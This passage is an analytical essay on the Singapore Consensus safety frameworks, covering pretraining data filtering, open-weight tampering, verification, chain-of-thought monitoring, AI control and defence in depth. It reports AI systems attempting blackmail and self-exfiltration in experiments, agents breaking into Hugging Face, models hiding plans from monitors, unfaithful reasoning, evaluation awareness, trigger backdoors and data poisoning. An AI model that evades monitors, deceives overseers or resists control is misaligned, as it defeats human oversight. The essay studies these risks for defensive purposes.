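Each of these has a cost in usefulness, and Casper and Mindermann concede that the methods are not always reliable or competitive in practice.

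Developers make models more robust mainly through adversarial training, in which they attack a model and then train it to respond safely to those attacks. Skilled attackers still get through, but developers have made attacks take much more effort. This helps more against casual misuse than against a patient attacker, who may need to succeed only once.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

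Most of the safeguards just described act on a model that has already learned something dangerous. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether it is better never to teach a model the dangerous knowledge. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The filter worked in two stages. First, a program searched every document for terms associated with dangerous biology and passed any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed. A small AI classifier could then read the rest and keep the harmless ones, and this took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of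 pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final phase.

They measured the results with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The test is flawed because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, when guessing at random among four options should score 25%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that does not show the options together. On this version the filtered models did no better than chance, and on tests of unrelated knowledge they did as well as the unfiltered model.

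In the more important test, the researchers tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models (training them further) on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it for the full 10,000 steps (a step is one update of the weights), more than ten times as many as safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. The main alternative, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, so a company that adapts such a model might remove the safeguard by accident.

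A clear weakness of the filtered models was that they could use a relevant passage to answer well when it was supplied with the question. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, so it complements filtering. However, no combination of methods withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

Ten thousand steps is also a modest barrier in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run more. They expect good data to be harder to obtain, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. That is plausible for the first attacker, but later attackers could use the same data for free if the first one published it.

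The models were small by current standards, and WMDP-Bio tests facts about biology, which are only part of what someone needs to make a weapon. The most important limit may be that filtering can prevent only some kinds of behaviour. Other researchers found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, and fails for propensities such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests. If they are right, removing examples of flattery from a chatbot's training data will not stop it from flattering users.

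The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus proposed teaching models harmless but false information about dangerous subjects. O'Brien and colleagues also tried this, using rewritten biology papers. The false information did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often increased the models' scores on the test.

Later work has mostly supported filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to models that work with proteins. Removing viral proteins from the training data made these models worse at tasks involving viruses without harming their performance on other tasks. The effect was stronger in larger models. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models on filtered data while also actively suppressing medical knowledge. To match an unfiltered model's performance on medical text, an attacker then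 needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning data as after filtering alone. The models had one billion parameters, so this figure may not hold for much larger ones.

Filtering training data has costs that benchmarks may not measure. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that dangerous passages often occur in otherwise harmless documents, so a filter that deletes whole documents also discards good data. It may also be harder to train a model to refuse requests about a subject if its training data contained little about it.

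### Why open-weight models became a separate priority

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. In 2025 the Singapore Consensus covered tampering with such models in its discussion of robustness. In 2026 open-weight models have their own heading, and Casper and Mindermann give two main reasons. Open-weight models are now only about 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and developers have begun to rate some closed models as a "high" risk for biological or cyber misuse, so comparable open-weight models may soon follow.

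A company that keeps its model on its own servers can filter questions and answers, watch for suspicious users and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Someone who downloads a model can leave out the filters and fine-tune away the refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Any protection therefore has to be in the weights and survive deliberate attempts to remove it.

This is why the filtering experiment matters so much for open-weight models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. Unlearning methods mostly hide it, and Casper and Mindermann report that the best ones withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. They call data curation the state of the art for resisting such tampering. Casper helped lead the O'Brien experiment, so he is partly judging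 his own work, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also ranks filtering among the most durable defences. It also says that researchers do not yet know which training content produces which capabilities, and recommends combining filtering with other safeguards.

The same property changes how developers should test these models. Testers need to fine-tune a model for harmful uses before release and measure the result, to learn what an attacker could turn it into. Casper and Mindermann say this is still uncommon.

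Keeping every powerful model closed would also have drawbacks. Open weights let outside researchers study a model in detail, and they prevent a few companies from holding all the power. Casper and Mindermann conclude that releasing some models openly could enable serious misuse, but that keeping others closed could hold back science or concentrate power.

Filtering can be more flexible in a closed system. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could leave dangerous biology out of a model's training data, then connect the model to a biology database only for trusted users. The model's ability to use text it is given, which is a weakness in an open-weight model, would let the provider choose who gets the knowledge.

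### Checking the finished system

Red-teaming is the most established form of verification, but like other tests it cannot show that no faults remain. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Systems that interact with each other are even harder to test. A self-driving car that is safe among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, which drive differently.

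Interpretability research tries to explain a system's behaviour by examining what happens inside it. In principle, it could distinguish a chatbot that has learned to be accurate from one that has learned to please testers. Some developers already use it to supplement their alignment tests. Casper and Mindermann are cautious because it is unclear whether the newer techniques are more useful than simpler ones. Their account also includes methods borrowed from psychology, which look for stable patterns in a model's behaviour without decoding its internal workings.

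Researchers can test these methods on models with known faults. The 2025 edition of *The Singapore Consensus* compares these "model organisms" to laboratory mice with induced diseases. For instance, researchers train a model to behave harmfully only when it sees a secret trigger, then check whether a safety test detects the fault. A test that misses a planted fault is unlikely to detect natural ones reliably, but finding the planted fault is weaker evidence that the test works, because natural faults may look different.

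Tampering with a model can also provide evidence that it is safe. If experts fine-tune a model aggressively and still cannot get it to explain how to grow a pathogen, it probably lacks the knowledge. That is much stronger evidence than a refusal. A developer could use it in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low in a given use.

### Whether anyone can verify a learned system

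All of these methods provide evidence, but an engineer may want something closer to proof. Proving that a program is correct requires an exact statement of what it should do, and nobody has one for a general-purpose chatbot. Developers describe how the chatbot should behave partly in prose and partly through training examples, and the model generalises from these in ways that nobody has written down. If the specification is incomplete, checking cannot establish that the system always behaves as it should.

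Dalrymple and colleagues take this problem seriously, although they defend an ambitious form of verification. They consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on complicated facts, so the rule would need a very detailed model of the world. A weaker rule would prohibit only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but this would require a reliable way to extract its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

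The guaranteed safe AI proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that others can check. The proposal's scale for verifiers runs from level 0 to level 10, with automated red-teaming at level 4. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can quantify how much of the range of possible situations it has not covered.

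The accuracy of the world model limits any guarantee. Suppose someone proves that a system will follow its specification for *n* steps, and the world model has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong at each step. The system will then follow the specification in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37% if *ε* is one in a thousand and 99.9% if *ε* is one in a million.

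Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection about specifications in several ways. A whole system can have a precise specification even if its parts do not. For example, engineers can specify that a car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can define exactly what it means to recognise one in a camera image. Some useful tasks are also narrow enough to specify now, such as making a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot produce certain pathogens. AI systems could help people write and criticise specifications. Finally, most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal account of what the system should do, so the difficulty is not unique to guaranteed safety.

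The first two answers are good, but they work best for cars and laboratory equipment. For a chatbot, they would secure the things around it but leave its advice unverified. The last answer is weaker because ordinary training can improve a system even with an incomplete specification, whereas a proof based on one may give people unwarranted confidence. Help from AI might eventually change this, and other fields have made similar progress. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and engineers later reduced the rate to below 0.4% per decade once they had a better theory.

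The 2026 edition treats guarantees as a long-term research direction. Casper and Mindermann write that methods for quantitative verification are not yet common or practical for frontier systems, and that current techniques cannot give strong assurances about how those systems behave. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark all helped write the guaranteed-safety proposal and sit on the committee behind the Consensus, so this assessment does not come from a group hostile to the idea. The 2025 edition was similarly cautious about current methods, although it gave "guaranteed safety by design" its own heading under design.

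The objection therefore holds for verification in the engineer's strict sense, at least for now. The Consensus defines verification more loosely to include qualitative evidence, so red-teaming counts even though it proves nothing about untested cases. Readers who know the word from aviation could easily expect too much from it. Formal proof is more realistic for the ordinary software around a model. A developer might prove, for example, that every reply passes through a filter before a user sees it, but would still need to test how much harmful flattery the filter misses.

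## Control and societal resilience after release

Even if a developer proves that every reply passes through a filter, someone still has to look at what the filter catches and act on it. The Singapore Consensus calls this work "control", and Casper and Mindermann note that it often takes the form of a feedback loop.

The loop repeats three steps: observe, compare and intervene. To control the flattering chatbot, for example, the developer could run a program that scans conversations and flags those in which the chatbot affirms a delusion. Staff would compare the flagged replies with the specification. If they found that most came late in very long conversations, they could make the chatbot suggest a break after an hour and keep running the program to see whether the problem became rarer. If the specification were bad, staff would be steering the chatbot towards the wrong behaviour.

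The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several ways to intervene. An operator can record an event, block or change a reply, flag unusual activity, trigger a failsafe or shut the system down. Shutting a system down can be difficult because, as Tegmark and colleagues point out, it may run on many machines, and if it is driving a car, something else has to take over the driving. Operators can also require a person to approve important actions, but people tend to trust automated systems too readily, and nobody could approve every reply in a chat service with millions of users.

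The 2025 edition had separate entries for off-switches and for overrides, which replace a harmful output with a safe one. The control area of the 2026 edition has neither, although a companion report on AI agents includes interruptibility and human oversight among its ten principles. The main 2026 report covers observing a system at length but has little on how to stop it.

The 2026 discussion of control also no longer includes Ashby's Law, a principle from cybernetics (the study of control and feedback). The law says that safety can generally be guaranteed only if the controller is at least as complex as the system it controls. A content filter is far simpler than the model it monitors, so by this principle it can reduce harm but cannot guarantee safety.

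### Three meanings of "control"

Control in the engineering sense applies to any running system, whether or not the system resists it. Content filters and off-switches are both examples.

Researchers usually use "AI control" more narrowly, to mean ways of staying safe when a system may try to defeat its safeguards. Alignment researchers try to make a system behave as intended, while AI control researchers prepare for the possibility that this has failed. Casper and Mindermann report that AI systems have attempted blackmail and tried to copy themselves out of their developers' computers, though only in controlled experiments and under specific circumstances. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI control as a nascent field.

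"Loss of control" is a type of harm in which people cannot regain control of AI systems, and assessing it belongs to the first area.

Suppose an AI agent deletes a company's files. If it misread an instruction, the company has an ordinary control problem. If it deleted the files to hide what it had done, it is the kind of system AI control research addresses. Neither case is a loss of control as long as the company can switch the agent off. But gradually handing influence to AI could cause a loss of control even if every monitor works perfectly.

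### Monitoring inputs, outputs and internal activity

Operators can monitor a system's inputs, outputs, written reasoning, and internal activations. Casper and Mindermann report that nearly all frontier systems have some monitoring, though its rigour varies, and that people often consider it essential to a safety case.

Content filters are among the best-established methods. A company might run each reply through a classifier that detects unsafe text before the user sees it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such filters very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but they need extra computing power and remain vulnerable to some attacks. Monitoring a system's internal activity could be an efficient way to detect deception, and some developers have begun doing this while their systems run, but the methods are not yet reliable.

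Operators can also depend less on monitors by limiting what a system can access. The harm from a failure depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can access, and what it is allowed to do. For example, an agent with access to cloud computing could create new computing resources for itself, which a customer service chatbot cannot do. These limits add expense and make systems less useful, so competition may push companies to relax them.

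### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor that reads the chain of thought may find a harmful plan before the model acts on it. This works only if the text reflects how the model reached its decision, which is not always true. Casper and Mindermann mention models that gave logical arguments for their multiple-choice test answers when they had relied on a hint, such as the correct answer always being "B".

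Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out five conditions that must all hold:

- The model writes out its reasoning, and needs to do so for complex tasks.
- People can read the text.
- The text matches the computation that the model actually performed.
- The monitor notices harmful behaviour in the text.
- Reading the text catches more than watching the model's actions alone would.

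The first condition is now in doubt for the most capable models. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and said the model could complete many more tasks without any written reasoning. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind says its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, is harder to monitor than earlier ones, although its reasoning is still legible and informative. Outsiders cannot easily replicate these self-assessments, but companies have little reason to exaggerate weaknesses in their own products.

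*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports experiments in which monitors missed what mattered even though the model needed its written reasoning to complete the task. This weakens the hope that a model will reveal its plan whenever a task is hard enough to require writing one. The experiments covered only harmless behaviour, so it remains unclear how often monitors would miss dangerous plans.

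A monitor also helps only if the developer runs it. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but it was not running at the time.

Davies and Bearman want developers to publish one indicator for each condition, such as the proportion of harmful behaviours that the monitor misses. They audited the disclosures of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found that no company reports all five indicators, although each indicator has been reported by at least one of them. Publication would make a decline visible and could reassure each company that its competitors are also making sacrifices to keep reasoning readable. However, publication may not stop the decline. OpenAI released Astra despite reporting that it was harder to monitor, and Davies and Bearman acknowledge that reputational pressure alone may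 be too weak.

### Training against a monitor

Casper and Mindermann warn that using a monitor's scores in training can make the monitor less reliable. Developers may be tempted to do so because the monitor already scores the model's behaviour.

Suppose a model produces 100 harmful plans in testing and the monitor flags 90 of them. The developer then trains the model until the monitor flags none. In the best case, the model has stopped making the 90 plans that the monitor could detect, and the other 10 remain undetected. In the worst case, it still makes all 100 but has learned to write them so that the monitor does not recognise them. The monitor flags nothing in either case, so the developer can no longer use it to tell which has happened.

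The system that learned to disguise its "let's hack" plans is a real example of this problem. When the monitor flags something, it is safer to find and fix the cause, such as a reward the model can earn by cheating. The monitor then remains an independent check on whether the fix worked.

Keeping the monitor out of training may not be enough to keep a model's written reasoning informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several other possible causes of decline. Developers can accidentally let the reasoning influence the model's grades. Even if they grade only the final answer, training that changes the answer can also change the reasoning, because the same model produces both. The paper adds another cause, a reward that does not match what the developer wants, and offers an initial remedy. Developers who try to avoid training on the reasoning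 therefore still need to test whether it remains informative.

### Hardware that can attest what is running

Some monitoring could be built into the chips that run AI models. If the hardware is trusted, these tools could reliably show who is running what, where, and on how much computing power. A regulator or auditor could then check a company's claims without inspecting its software, and governments could use the same tools to check compliance with agreements between them.

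The two editions emphasise different uses. Tegmark and colleagues describe tools that let the owner of a data centre know what customers are running, and that could block a job if it fails an authentication check. Casper and Mindermann pay more attention to privacy and describe confidential computing, which keeps the owner from learning what a customer runs unless the customer chooses to share a statement about it. This approach is probably easier for companies to accept, but it gives outsiders less information by default.

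Engineers still have to make these tools efficient and build them into existing data centres. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that some techniques need specialised chips and that hardware cannot monitor for every kind of threat. A regulator who knows that a company is training a large model, for instance, would not know from this whether the model flatters its users.

### Using AI to oversee AI

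People may be unable to check the work of systems that know more than they do or are much faster. Scalable oversight is research on how less capable systems, or people with their help, could oversee more capable ones. Researchers might give the weaker overseer more computing power, or have two capable systems debate so a judge can compare their arguments. Casper and Mindermann say these approaches might not work for systems far beyond human ability.

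They also note that nobody has verified that the overseeing systems are themselves aligned. This already matters because developers increasingly use AI to automate their own safety evaluation and oversight. If the overseer has the same fault as the system it checks, more oversight of the same kind may not reveal that fault. Staff may also gradually lose track of how their own company's safety process works.

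A different proposal, from work led by Bengio, is to use systems that are not agents as guardrails. A "Scientist AI" would pursue no goals of its own. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action violates any plausible interpretation of the safety specification, and block the action if the risk was too high. This could avoid having one untrustworthy agent supervise another. The approach still depends on the quality of the specification, and both editions discuss it as something that could be built.

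The 2026 edition opens its section on highly capable systems by warning about "safetywashing", which means justifying research as safety work when it has no net value for safety. Scalable oversight is an obvious candidate, because if people can judge work that used to be too difficult for them to check, they can also train models to do more of it. A developer could use this to build systems that humans cannot reliably monitor, while describing the research as a safety measure.

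The warning is useful because the Consensus defines its field by the purpose of the research, and almost anyone can claim a good purpose. But Casper and Mindermann give no test for net value. A funder could start by asking whether a company would pay for the work anyway to improve its products. That would weaken the case for spending a limited safety budget on the work, though it wouldn't make the work harmful. Checking whether overseeing systems are trustworthy has a stronger claim to that budget, since a company can sell a product without doing this check.

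### From three areas to four

In 2025, control had three parts: monitoring of AI systems, monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem, and societal resilience, which had only one paragraph. In 2026, the last two became the basis of a fourth area. It covers ecosystem monitoring, incident response, and infrastructure and institutions for AI agents. Several topics moved:

| Topic | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 |
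| --- | --- | --- |
| Written reasoning | Mainly development, under verification | Control |
| Monitoring of users | Control, under system monitoring | Societal resilience |
| Origin of AI content and models | Control, under ecosystem monitoring | Societal resilience |
| Identification of AI agents | Control, under ecosystem monitoring | Societal resilience |
| Incident response | Control, in several places | Societal resilience |
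| Developers' internal use of AI | No entry under control | Societal resilience |

The stated reason for the new area is that misuse and malfunctions have grown. Casper and Mindermann report that misuse for cyberattacks and sexual abuse material grew especially steeply.

A rise in incidents does not by itself show that prevention is getting worse. Revenue from frontier models rose by over 400% in a year, so the number of incidents could have grown even if each use had become safer. Known methods could have prevented some of the incidents, which is as much a reason to apply those methods as to prepare for failure. Still, a hospital that loses its computers to an attack needs working backups whatever the rate of attacks per user. Open-weight models strengthen the case for preparing, because nobody can recall them once they are public.

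### Monitoring the wider ecosystem

Ecosystem monitoring tracks how AI systems spread and what people do with them. Part of it is establishing provenance, or where content and models came from. Developers can watermark generated images or attach data about their origin, and researchers can trace which open-weight model another model derives from. People can remove watermarks, but Casper and Mindermann compare them to fingerprints, which help investigators even though criminals can avoid leaving them. They consider standardisation and adoption a bigger obstacle to marking content than the technology.

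Companies also monitor their users. The 2025 edition described monitoring as a way to find people who misuse a system, and the 2026 edition adds people whom the system may harm psychologically. For example, a company could look for users whose delusions its chatbot is reinforcing and offer them help. But it would have to read very private conversations, and false alarms could hinder researchers who are testing the system for faults.

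The most important addition is developers' internal use of AI. Developers use their most capable models internally first, without external oversight, including to build new models. Outsiders lack basic measures of this use, such as how research work is divided between people and AI, or whether automated safety research is keeping pace with automated capability research. Casper and Mindermann suggest secure infrastructure that would keep authorities informed about internal uses above a regulatory threshold. Internal use does not fit under resilience after release, since the models may not have been released, but it can already harm outsiders. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, came from a developer's own evaluation.

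AI agents need their own infrastructure. If an agent books a flight or posts on a website, other people may need to know that it is an agent and who is responsible for it. Casper and Mindermann see the most agreement on credentials that identify agents. Compliance is uneven, and some popular agents ignore the files in which websites list pages that automated programs should avoid. Infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour is less mature. Proposals for institutions, such as reputation systems and new market rules for agents, are even more speculative.

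### How much is known about resilience

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides resilience measures by whether they help society to resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards. A hospital facing cyberattacks, for example, could require a second proof of identity at login (resist), isolate infected computers while others keep running (absorb), restore its records from offline backups (recover), and report the attack so that others can improve their defences (adapt).

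Backups and login checks are familiar from ordinary computer security. There is little evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI-enabled harm, and the Report draws its examples from risks that did not involve AI. Some defences may also help attackers. A model that finds software flaws lets defenders repair them, but an attacker with the same model can exploit those not yet repaired.

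Resilience work receives little funding, partly because its benefits go to everyone rather than to a single company. The UK AI Security Institute awarded grants totalling up to £4 million for safeguarding societal systems, whereas private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes technical work on resilience, but the amount for resilience cannot be determined from that total.

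### Whether resilience is technical safety work

The Singapore Consensus excludes AI policy research, yet its fourth area includes public education about AI, government preparation for terrorism and the ability of institutions to recover from disruption. These seem hard to study without studying policy. The area could also expand almost without limit. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail problems kept staff from getting to work. A plan for resilience to AI might similarly have to include the railways. Relying on resilience also raises a question of fairness, because developers already bear only part of the harm and may feel less pressure to prevent it if society agrees to absorb it.

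However, much of the work in this area is engineering. Watermarks, agent credentials and software repair tools pose technical problems that changing the law would not solve. A framework based on defence in depth would also be incomplete without its last layer.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) gives another reason to include resilience. In an extreme incident, authorities might have to restrict or shut down critical infrastructure to contain an AI system, and doing so would itself cause serious harm. A country that cannot cope without its data centres may hesitate to switch them off, so the usefulness of an off-switch depends partly on resilience. The paper also calls resilience measures highly tractable compared with slowing AI development or solving alignment. They are probably easier to agree on, but that is a weak reason to rely on them when there is so little evidence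 of how well they work.

Screening of DNA orders is hard to classify. Companies that make DNA to order can check each request for dangerous genetic sequences and verify who the customer is. The Consensus defines its scope as work that makes AI systems more trustworthy. Developing accurate screening is technical work, but it does not do that, and the same check would stop someone who had learned everything from textbooks without using AI. Screening also prevents an attack instead of helping people recover from one, so the fourth area covers more than what happens after prevention fails. Like backups and public education, screening protects society without changing the AI.

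Screening therefore belongs in any plan to reduce biological risk from AI, especially from open-weight models, but calling it technical AI safety research stretches the term. A funder who adopts the wider definition should expect to need biologists as well as computer scientists, and not assume that money spent on screening will improve any model.

Incident reporting fits the field better because the reports are about AI systems. Tegmark and colleagues want infrastructure that records what AI systems do, so that investigators can reconstruct a failure. Researchers have to decide what to record, how to protect users' privacy, and how to make reports from different companies comparable. For example, Anthropic's public account of a September 2025 attempt to automate cyberattacks with its Claude models could help other companies look for similar activity on their own systems.

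Technical research cannot settle who must report, how quickly, or whether a company may face penalties for what it reveals. Those decisions largely determine whether the recording system receives any useful reports. Casper and Mindermann accept this when they ask policymakers to establish reporting infrastructure that would give researchers better evidence. Policy research can be left out of designing a reporting system, but a government that wants to run one will also need to study companies' incentives to report.

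## How the areas overlap and depend on one another

The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* places incident reporting under societal resilience. But an incident report is also evidence about risk, and a developer can use it to retrain a model or improve a filter. The 2025 edition anticipates overlaps of this kind and presents its three areas as a Venn diagram.

One example is an external filter that blocks questions about bioweapons. If the system is the language model alone, the filter counts as control, because it monitors the system from outside and intervenes. If the system includes the filter, building the filter counts as development, because it is part of building the system.

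The caption has the wrong numbers for these two cases. In the 2025 edition, risk assessment is Area 1, development is Area 2 and control is Area 3. The caption begins with that numbering, but for the filter it has Area 2 where it should have Area 3, and Area 1 where it should have Area 2. Taken literally, this would make adding a filter to a chatbot a form of risk assessment, which contradicts the edition's definitions. It is almost certainly a slip, and the reasoning works with the correct numbers.

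The glossary complicates the example because it counts content filters as part of an AI system. Yet both editions include a company that filters its chatbot's replies in their discussion of control. The tasks are easier to classify than the filter itself. Training the filter and measuring what it misses are part of development, while running it and acting on what it catches are part of control.

A claim that a product is safe depends on which system testers evaluated. Suppose they send a chatbot 1,000 dangerous questions. The model alone answers 100 of them, and a filter blocks 95 of those answers. The model fails on 10% of the questions, and the product, which includes the filter, fails on 0.5%. Someone who downloads the model without the filter gets the 10% failure rate.

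A product can also be less safe than the model it is built on. Casper and Mindermann report that a model is often more likely to comply with harmful requests when it runs as an agent than when it runs as a chatbot. They want evaluation reports to record the system's version, its environment and the criteria for success, which would at least tell readers which system was tested.

The corresponding figure in the 2026 edition has a box for each of the four areas, with a one-line definition in each. It no longer includes the bioweapons filter or the explanation of overlaps. The boxes separate development, which covers methods used before deployment, from control, which covers tools for use afterwards.

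The box's definition of control is simpler, but it leaves out the period when a developer has a working model and has not yet released it. The glossary's definition is better here because it covers monitoring a system from the time it is created. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, so monitoring them would have been control under the glossary's definition but arguably not under the box's.

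### Red-teaming, interpretability and safety cases

Red-teaming appears under both risk assessment and development. Casper and Mindermann even cite the same attack competition from 2025 in both places. What decides the area is how people use the attacks that succeed:

- If managers use the success rate to decide whether to release a model, the red-teaming is risk assessment.
- If engineers check whether the model broke its specification, it is verification, which is part of development.
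- If they train the model to resist those attacks, it is also development, but as part of building the system.
- If operators find a hole in a running product and adjust its filter, it is control.

A team can do all of this with one set of attacks, as long as it keeps some out of training to test the result.

Interpretability work falls into different areas depending on when researchers look inside the model and whether they change anything. Both editions put most of this work under verification, because researchers use it to check a finished model. It counts as control if a company reads the model's internal activity while customers are using it. If engineers alter the model's internal representation of a concept such as deception, the work counts as system design.

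Safety cases are harder to place because they combine evidence from several areas. Suppose a developer argues that its chatbot adds very little to the risk of a biological attack. The developer could point to training data without dangerous biology (development), a filter that catches most questions the model fails to refuse (control), and DNA companies that screen their orders (societal resilience). The conclusion is about how much risk remains, so the safety case is best classed as risk assessment. Both editions also discuss safety cases under risk assessment, including what they have to cover: the whole life of the system, all of its safeguards, and the way its components interact with the outside world.

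Engineers in aviation and nuclear power used safety cases before AI developers did. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025) found that AI developers had made only limited use of them. Several leading companies refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, and some use them or a similar analysis to justify the safeguards they add when a model reaches a capability threshold. Experts still disagree about whether the method suits general-purpose AI.

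One reason for doubt is that companies often don't compare their arguments with what happens later. The Second Key Update describes an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes. It also cites research showing that even leading companies often had no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents. Without such a system, a safety case can remain unchanged after an incident has disproved one of its assumptions.

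### What the areas need from one another

Risk assessment is useful only if it leads to work in other areas. In 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI could not rule out that their new models might help someone create biological weapons. The Second Key Update (Bengio et al.) reports that all three responded with tighter security, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring. Inconclusive test results were therefore enough to change what the companies did in development and control.

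Assessors also need evidence from systems in use. Before release, developers can only estimate how often a system will fail and in what ways. After release, they can correct those estimates with actual numbers from logs and incident reports, but only if the people who run the system record the failures that the assessors were worried about.

Societal resilience depends on risk assessment for advance warning. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, so a dangerous ability that testers find in a closed model today could be available for anyone to download within a year. Casper and Mindermann give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with much stronger hacking abilities than earlier ones. They report that scientists broadly expect comparable abilities to spread, in some cases through open-weight models with ineffective safeguards. New models had already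 increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%.

A hospital can use those months to repair its software, but only if it first hears about the new ability and someone writes the repairs. If the developer keeps its test results to itself, the hospital loses some or all of that time.

### Defence in depth

The frameworks justify having several kinds of safeguard by appeal to defence in depth. In the Second Key Update, Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a layer of protection with holes in it, and harm occurs when a threat passes through a hole in every slice. Their layers are:

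- training interventions, such as teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests
- deployment interventions, such as filters
- post-deployment monitoring, such as watermarks that help people trace AI-generated content
- societal resilience

These layers are different from the four areas of the Singapore Consensus, although both documents appeal to the same principle. Risk assessment is not a layer, because a test can reveal holes in the layers but does not itself stop anyone from misusing a model. An area may also contain more than one layer. Data filtering and refusal training both belong to development, for example, so a company could use both and still have nothing in place after release. Funding research in every area therefore doesn't guarantee that a given product has several layers of protection.

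The argument for defence in depth has three premises, some better supported than others: no single safeguard is enough, different safeguards fail for different reasons, and assessors can find out how strong each safeguard is.

### No single safeguard is enough

This is the best-supported premise. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers could get past models' safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. The figure comes from developers' reports on prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. It covers major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, so it does not describe the newest models. The success rate fell over that period.

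If every attempt is independent and equally likely to succeed, a 50% chance of at least one success in ten attempts implies about a 6.7% chance per attempt, since 1 − (1 − 0.067)^10 is about 0.5. On the same assumptions, an attacker would have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, and about a 97% chance in 50. A safeguard that stops 93% of attempts therefore gives little protection against someone who can keep trying.

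The assumptions may be wrong. Perhaps half of the attacks always work and the other half never do. The success rate would then be 50% on the first attempt, and repeating the same attacks would not raise it. The ten-attempt figure is consistent with either case, so developers should also publish the success rate for each attempt.

The calculation also shows how control can make up for a weakness that remains after development. Suppose a company notices failed attacks and suspends an account after three. If each attempt has a 6.7% chance of success, the attacker's overall chance falls from 50% to about 19%, although the model is no better at refusing. The benefit shrinks if attackers open new accounts, which the 2025 edition of *The Singapore Consensus* lists among the ways they evade monitoring.

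Other safeguards, such as unlearning and watermarks, also have weaknesses. Attackers can also interfere with training. The Second Key Update cites research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could make a model misbehave when given a particular prompt.

### Whether safeguards fail for different reasons

Defence in depth is attractive because several mediocre safeguards seem to combine into a very good one. If a company has three layers of safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks, and the misses are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

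Now suppose that 5% of attacks exploit a weakness that all three layers share, so those attacks always get through. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, so testing each layer separately would give the same results as before. But all three now fail together about 5% of the time, 50 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

| Layers | Attacks that get past all of them |
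| --- | --- |
| Three independent layers | 0.1% |
| Three layers with a shared weakness to 5% of attacks | About 5% |
| The same three, plus a fourth with the same weakness | About 5% |
| The same three, plus an independent fourth layer | About 0.5% |

The fourth layer also misses 10% of attacks in both of the last two rows. It cuts failures by 90% if it is independent, but hardly at all if it shares the weakness. A company that already has three similar filters should look for a different kind of safeguard before buying a fourth.

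Shared weaknesses are easy to create by accident. If a developer forgets to prohibit flattery in its chatbot's specification, engineers who use that specification to train the model, build the filter and write the tests will all overlook flattery, so adding layers will not help. Evaluation awareness is another possible shared weakness, because a model that recognises tests could behave well in all of them. Companies also create shared weaknesses when they use copies of one model as the chatbot, the filter and the monitor.

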